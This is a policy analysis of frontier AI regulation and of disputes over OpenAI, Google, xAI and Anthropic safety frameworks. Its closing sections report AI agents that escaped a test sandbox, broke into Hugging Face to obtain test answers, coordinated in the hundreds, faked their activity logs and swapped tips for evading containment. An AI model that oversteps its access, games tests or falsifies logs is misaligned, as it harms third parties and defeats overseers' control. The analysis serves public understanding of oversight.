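Opponents of preemption are mostly open to a federal rule, but they worry that it would replace stronger state laws with something weaker. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a broad coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to. States have also acted faster than Congress, which has passed no frontier AI law, while California, New York and Illinois have each passed one.

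A developer can currently comply with all three state laws by following the strictest on each point, so the patchwork is less of a burden than it may seem. If states began to prescribe different safeguards, a company might have to train or restrict the same model in incompatible ways.

The case for overriding state laws depends largely on what Congress would offer in exchange. The Senate's September draft would have overridden them but created a federal power to block a dangerous model, which no state has. A supporter of strict regulation could reasonably accept that. The White House's March recommendations offered nothing similar. The House draft would at least have limited the override to three years, so states could have regulated again if Congress had done little by then.

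### The unpublished federal framework

The Trump administration became more interested in frontier models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. In June, President Trump signed an order on "advanced artificial intelligence innovation and security". According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the order's last required step was a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

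Outsiders know the framework mainly from press reports. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes a 30-day period in which the government reviews a model before release. The developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit its own employees' use. If the reports are right, the framework deals with internal use more directly than California's SB 53, which only requires developers to assess and summarise the risk from such use. Smaller companies that publish their models' weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, and they worried that customers would prefer products that seemed to have government approval.

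Secrecy makes the framework hard to judge. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could see the policy it might write into law. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, such as those about weapons, but those reasons don't apply to the rules on who may take part or what happens to a model that does badly.

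Whether the programme is voluntary in practice is also debatable. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress calls this an implicit threat to every developer and argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. The think tank is critical of the administration, and a company might join for other reasons, including help with security. But the June action showed that the government can remove a model from the market without an AI safety statute, and developers had no published standard for predicting when it would.

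### The White House accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the White House commitments in 2023, did not sign the accord.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

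1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

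Banks organise risk management in much the same way. For AI companies, the third layer goes furthest beyond earlier promises, because safety frameworks usually let developers decide on outside testing themselves. The clause on hacking is a response to incidents that summer, in which several companies' models broke out of their test environments.

However, the accord has no capability thresholds and no promise like the one in Seoul to stop if a risk becomes too great, so a company could have excellent controls for carrying out a weak safety policy. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they, not the government, will decide what counts as good controls.

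The accord is not legally binding, though President Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The text allows that laws may eventually follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the accord only "a start", and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, presenting it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

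State law could give the accord some legal force. California's Attorney General could sue OpenAI for ignoring the four layers if the company wrote them into its published safety framework, but would have much weaker grounds if it left them out. Preempting state laws would therefore weaken the president's accord too.

President Trump also talked about a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A task force can coordinate agencies, but it needs a statute to impose new duties on developers.

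### How China registers a model

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect. They apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers almost any general chatbot offered to the public in mainland China. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch one:

1. The company assesses its training data, its model and its safeguards against an official standard, or hires an assessor to do so.
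2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, together with its user terms, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and put their own questions to the model.
4. The national office of the Cyberspace Administration reviews the application and either registers the service or sends it back for changes.
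5. The company launches the chatbot and displays its registration number.

The company must also file details of its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch. A firm that builds an app on a model someone else has registered follows a simpler local procedure. The Interim Measures use the term "filing" rather than "licensing", but a company that launches without registering risks an order to suspend its service. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

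The standard that companies test against began as a technical document in 2024 and later became a national standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and sets numerical pass marks:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
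| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Those questions cover China's political system, history and culture, so the Hangzhou chatbot has to answer them acceptably.

Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are types of discrimination. The others involve commercial wrongdoing, such as stealing trade secrets; violations of personal rights, such as privacy; and unreliability in sensitive uses, such as medical advice.

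Severe risks get much less attention. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test questions or pass marks for these abilities. The assessment might include a question about bomb-making under terrorism, but it would not show whether a model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen. The requirement also applies only to public services, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it.

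### China's safety framework and its companies' promises

A committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It comes much closer to Western safety frameworks, warning that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and could escape human control. It also recommends grading risks by severity. The framework is voluntary, but it matters because the same committee writes the standards used in registration, so models may later be tested for the risks it describes.

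Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to have safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and do research on frontier risks. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the original text had no thresholds at which a company would stop. Zhipu, unlike most of the others, also signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a frontier risk framework with "red lines" that a model must not cross, but other companies don't have to follow it.

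China may be preparing more binding rules. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. According to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, on the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could cover training and internal use, which registration mostly doesn't cover. Chinese officials already examine models before launch, so China could add tests for weapons or hacking more easily than a country without such a system.

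### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (the figure California uses), use the most advanced technology, and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign developers must appoint a representative in South Korea.

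If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem or suspend the service. If the developer disobeys, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none was possible before January 2027. The fine is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, but it could lose its Korean customers if ordered to suspend its service.

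Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 puts promoting AI ahead of controlling it. The act created a national AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government measures. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can investigate and advise the company, but the act has no penalties. Officials can still pressure a company by naming it publicly, which works better on domestic firms that depend on good relations with ministries than on foreign developers.

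The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, although its government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful ones. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body whose technical specialists test models, often before release. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. Finding them had become harder, though. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting biological weapons advice from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A developer can learn a lot from such a test, but it can also refuse the institute access, offer too little time for testing, or release the model despite a bad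 result.

### Sorting the approaches

The table sorts these governments, along with the EU and the three US states, by when their main controls apply and who decides what counts as safe enough.

| Government | When control applies | Who writes the safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| China | Before release: a public service must register | The state |
| EU | Before and after release, but without a permit | Legislators in outline, experts in the Code of Practice, then each developer, whose criteria the Commission can reject |
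| South Korea | Before and after release, but without a permit | Legislators in outline; the ministry sets the method, and the developer assesses its own risks |
| California, New York and Illinois | Mostly at and after release, when a developer must publish its framework and keep to it | Each developer |
| US federal government | Before release if the developer agrees; export controls after release in one case | Companies under the accord; the administration in its unpublished framework |
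| United Kingdom | Before release if the developer agrees | The AI Security Institute for tests; the developer for what follows |
| Japan | Mostly after harm, through investigation and advice | The government, in guidelines that do not bind |

Control before release matters most for models with downloadable weights, because a government can't recall copies that people already have. China has the firmest control before release, but it applies mainly to speech and services, so a developer that only publishes its weights may not need to register. Britain tests models directly for weapons and hacking abilities before release, but only with the developer's consent. The EU comes closest to combining a legal duty before release with attention to severe risks, though developers there don't need permission to release a model.

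## What happens when a company reinterprets or rewrites its safety framework?

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but someone first has to decide what the framework required. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of ignoring their frameworks, and in most of these disputes the company answered that the rule did not apply to the model it had released. Anthropic instead openly removed its strictest promise. Much of the evidence comes from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog critical of all four companies, so it helps to compare its claims with the companies' own documents.

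### OpenAI's safeguards for a "High" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against both misuse and misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches the High capability level in cybersecurity. The misalignment safeguards protect against harmful actions by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In its system card, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but assumed it had as a precaution. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards against misuse. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

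The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by leaving out the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Indirect tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

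The framework's text supports the critics, because it ties the safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal use, not to autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI published this reading alongside the model instead of amending the framework beforehand. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It still went ahead without the safeguards, although it had assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability when it was unsure about that.

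The accusation also has a gap, because a regulator would have to show that OpenAI's staff were using the model on a large scale. That seems likely for a company's best coding model, but outsiders can't confirm it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model's release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

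### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It has three tiers of risk for each of three categories: hacking, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control, for example, if it works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. Harmful manipulation is a fourth category, but OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for it.

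OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in July, after a preview in June, and GPT-6 Astra in September. It didn't publish a tier for any of them in any category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Its main complaint was that OpenAI hadn't published an assessment for loss of control, shortly after disclosing that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

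OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. (Under the April 2025 version, that rating required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards to match, but the complaint was about the other document.)

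In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to test before release whether a model may have reached a new tier, and to publish "details of these assessments" at launch. But the framework uses tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and never expressly commits OpenAI to publishing a tier for every model. OpenAI could therefore argue that a missing tier does not break its commitments.

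A missing assessment would be much harder to defend, because SB 53 itself requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. The Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement, which is one way to lose control of a model, but lists self-copying and resistance to shutdown only as topics for research. A legal case would probably depend on whether OpenAI had assessed Astra for these dangers and where it had reported the results.

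### Google, xAI and the question of which models a rule covers

Google's framework committed it to new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

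The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which the model had passed. A week later Google published a model card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, which the timing makes plausible but doesn't prove.

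Google's first answer is weak whichever model it was using. The rule depends on performance, and a mode that more than doubles a model's score on a reasoning test has arguably improved the model materially, even if the weights are the same. A puzzle score is poor evidence of danger, but a new evaluation is meant to find out whether dangerous abilities have risen too. Users had no way to check the second answer, but if true, it would satisfy the rule as Gallagher quotes it, because the clause requires Google to evaluate the model and doesn't mention publishing the results.

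xAI's rule was easier to check. Its framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

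Coding models increasingly work as agents, and an agent that falsely reports that its program passed every test can do real damage, even if someone who uses it only to write code may care less about how it answers general questions. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater in such uses, and the rule as Gallagher describes it has no exception for them. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

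SB 53 was not yet in force in August 2025, so California couldn't have penalised xAI. If a company broke a rule like this today, the Attorney General would have a much simpler case than against OpenAI, because a published score would prove the breach unless the company could show that the rule didn't cover the model.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold triggered a stricter set of safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated one such set, ASL-3, which included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left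 the sets for more dangerous models largely undefined. It could always revise the policy, but many people understood the promise as a commitment to stop even if rivals carried on.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, of 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. The policy recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious insider, including the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, better red-teaming and published reports. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry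 recommendations on its own.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay developing and releasing a model at roughly this level of ability in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can show that the risk is contained. The promise doesn't apply if even one close rival is careless, which is also when competition would put the most pressure on Anthropic's own standards.

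Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and described this as a clarification. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the definition of the AI-research threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define. This reason may well be sound, but the change also makes the two remaining promises to delay less likely to apply. Version 3.4 was still current in early December 2026.

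### A detailed promise and a binding one

To comply with California's SB 53, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the framework covers how the company evaluates and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

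The two documents can coexist because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework, but doesn't require it to include every safety promise in that framework. One practical reason to separate them is that the voluntary policy covers the most extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence, while California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Separating them also lets Anthropic change its voluntary promises without changing the framework that the Attorney General enforces.

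| | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary | Voluntary | Written to comply with SB 53 |
| **If safeguards fall short** | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | Anthropic will delay in two competitive situations and "strongly consider" pausing in others | No binding safeguards attached to the risk tiers, according to Gallagher |
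| **Main content** | Capability thresholds with required safeguards | Public safety goals, a risk report every three to six months, outside review in some cases | How Anthropic assesses and reduces catastrophic risk and responds to incidents |
| **Can California enforce it?** | No, SB 53 was not in force until 2026 | Not directly | Yes |

If Anthropic failed to publish a risk report for a year, it would break its voluntary policy, but California could penalise it only if it had made the same promise in its compliance framework. If Anthropic skipped a test it had promised in that framework, the Attorney General could sue. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a dishonest risk report could violate it even if only the voluntary policy required the report. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can also question Anthropic about its safeguards, whichever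 document describes them.

OpenAI now has a similar arrangement. It uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements, and the Frontier Governance Framework for compliance. But the two are less clearly separated, because the Frontier Governance Framework states that they "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. The Attorney General could argue that this makes parts of the Preparedness Framework enforceable. OpenAI would presumably reply that it had named only the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53.

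When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", as Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*. Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned its most important safety promise and gave its reasons. The law played no part in this, because the promise was in a separate document from the compliance framework.

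### Can one company keep a costly promise?

Anthropic's main justification is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism).

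Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the work on version 3.0, also argues that a very demanding commitment can make it harder for a company to test honestly whether the commitment applies. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, because the safeguards would probably have had to withstand attacks by states. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable, though Karnofsky thinks Anthropic never made an unreasonable call.

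Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. A company may become unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. If it paused during that period of uncertainty, it would look alarmist, and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

Gallagher cites two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. On this view, Anthropic's reasoning is sincere and also shows why nobody should have relied on the promise.

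The argument is strong against a promise to stop for years whatever others do, but much weaker against smaller sacrifices. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic itself paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing releases is a smaller sacrifice than pausing training, and Anthropic chose the timing, but a leading company still held back its products when no law required it to.

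Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did so, Amodei writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. This works best for practices that rivals can copy cheaply, and a long pause would be expensive to copy.

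### Was it a bad rule?

Anthropic also defends the change as a fix for problems in the earlier version. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.

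Revising a rule can improve it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that a rushed test is worse than a later one. This change probably improved the rule, although it also made it less strict.

Karnofsky believes a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Building filters to block weapons advice was such a goal, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made them so robust without the policy. Protecting a model against the best-resourced states was not achievable, since a RAND report described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky also worries that the focus on preventing the theft of model weights drew effort away from less glamorous security work.

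Version 3.0 therefore introduced public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One was to build a system that finds ways past the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside hackers combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can produce real work, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

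Critics object to the broken promise itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that the company won't keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

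The evidence of bad design justifies much of the rewrite, including clearer thresholds and more realistic security goals. It doesn't by itself justify removing the promise to pause, because Anthropic could have corrected the thresholds and kept the promise. Karnofsky answers that the promise itself distorted the tests. But outside evaluators with full access could also reduce that distortion, since they would have less to lose from an unwelcome result. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends mostly on the argument about competition.

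### Why penalties can lead companies to promise less

A law that punishes broken promises makes promises more expensive. Suppose a company makes a promise only if it expects to gain more than it loses:

**benefit of promising > chance of breaking the promise × (damage to reputation + legal cost)**

A hypothetical company is deciding whether to promise a safeguard that it has a 10% chance of failing to deliver. The promise is worth $5 million in trust and recruitment, and breaking it would do $40 million of damage to the company's reputation. The expected loss is $4 million, so the company makes the promise. If a lawsuit would add $20 million to the damage, the expected loss rises to $6 million and the company doesn't make the promise. It could also word the promise vaguely, and may keep most of the benefit if readers don't notice the difference.

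The companies' legal frameworks look roughly as this reasoning predicts. Anthropic's is thinner than its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's has many qualifications. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and expects other companies to do the same. However, the evidence doesn't support blaming SB 53 for the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law, and the promise was not in the document that California enforces. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also a small deterrent for companies of this size.

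Several changes to the law could weaken the incentive. A minimum standard would prevent a company from escaping a duty by leaving it out of its framework. The EU partly does this, since the AI Office can reject a framework that falls short of the AI Act. Regulators could also treat a company that promptly reports a missed goal more leniently than one that hides it, which would make ambitious goals less risky to publish. A notice period before a developer weakens its framework would give outsiders time to object, while letting the company correct a bad rule.

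Making every published safety promise enforceable would close the gap between the two kinds of document, but on its own this would probably do more harm than good. A company could respond by deleting its voluntary policy, and the public would lose the more informative document.

These changes would address Kaplan's objection only if they applied to rivals too. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators based inside companies, and would limit how fast developers can advance the most capable models. If such a law bound every leading developer, a company that slowed down for safety would lose much less ground, at least to competitors in the countries that adopted it.

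## What could regulators do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The EU's AI Act may have required a report, but its wording is ambiguous. The toughest response came from California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

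### The attack and how it became public

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment without open internet access, but the agents got out. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke in to get them. The agents ran on more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

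About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which summarises California's complaint. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one (Radar Digital, *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests*, 2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its products. No account of the attack mentions an injury.

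Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI also let two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, so the public learned much less about the company's conduct than about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could set these limits because no law had required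 an investigation.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the table shows how each applies to the attack.

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals model weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported theft of OpenAI's weights, and no reported injury |
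| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, as the definition requires, but the damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce deception, and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents faked logs during a test of hacking skill, so this is open to argument |

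SB 53's rule on deception comes closest to covering the attack. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests of deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the faked logs could still fall under the rule.

The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the law does not say how to measure. The state seems to have the better argument, because agents that can coordinate in their hundreds, break into a company and hide their activity from their overseers have much of what a catastrophic cyberattack would require. OpenAI could argue that agents hiding their attempts to cheat on a test do not make a disaster with 50 deaths more likely.

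Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, but the office did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That describes the law fairly but does not address the faked logs.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it would not have helped even if it had already been in force. California's data-breach law requires a hacked company to reveal the breach, but KQED found no equivalent requirement for a company whose AI did the hacking to tell the public.

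State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argues that it would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits earlier. Both claims are plausible, but SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack, because a yearly audit could easily miss a test that goes wrong between visits. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. Governor Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

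### Was it a serious incident under EU law?

The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, but it covers more types of harm than California's. The attack caused no reported death or serious harm to health, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is possible, but hard to argue because the platform mostly kept working.

The remaining possibility is a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so the attack might qualify if the private data the agents accessed included information about people in Europe. If the servers had held only test answers, the same attack would probably not qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but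 that future incidents may not be.

The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. That description fits agents breaking into another company's servers much better than anything in the Act's own list does. But violating the Code is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would have to use the Code as evidence of what the Act requires.

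Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to models being tested, because it exempts research. The exemption would be easier to claim for the unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 to customers in June and released it in July.

The incident report that the Commission confirmed in September was about a different event. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages, swapping answers to test questions and tips for evading containment, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Researchers revealed the takeover on 4 September, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed three days later that OpenAI had filed a report.

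Regnier also warned publicly, "We have seen many losses of control recently." He said that the Commission took this extremely seriously. He also pointed to its new powers over AI companies (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). He told reporters that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about remedies (Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and it stayed secret* (2026)).

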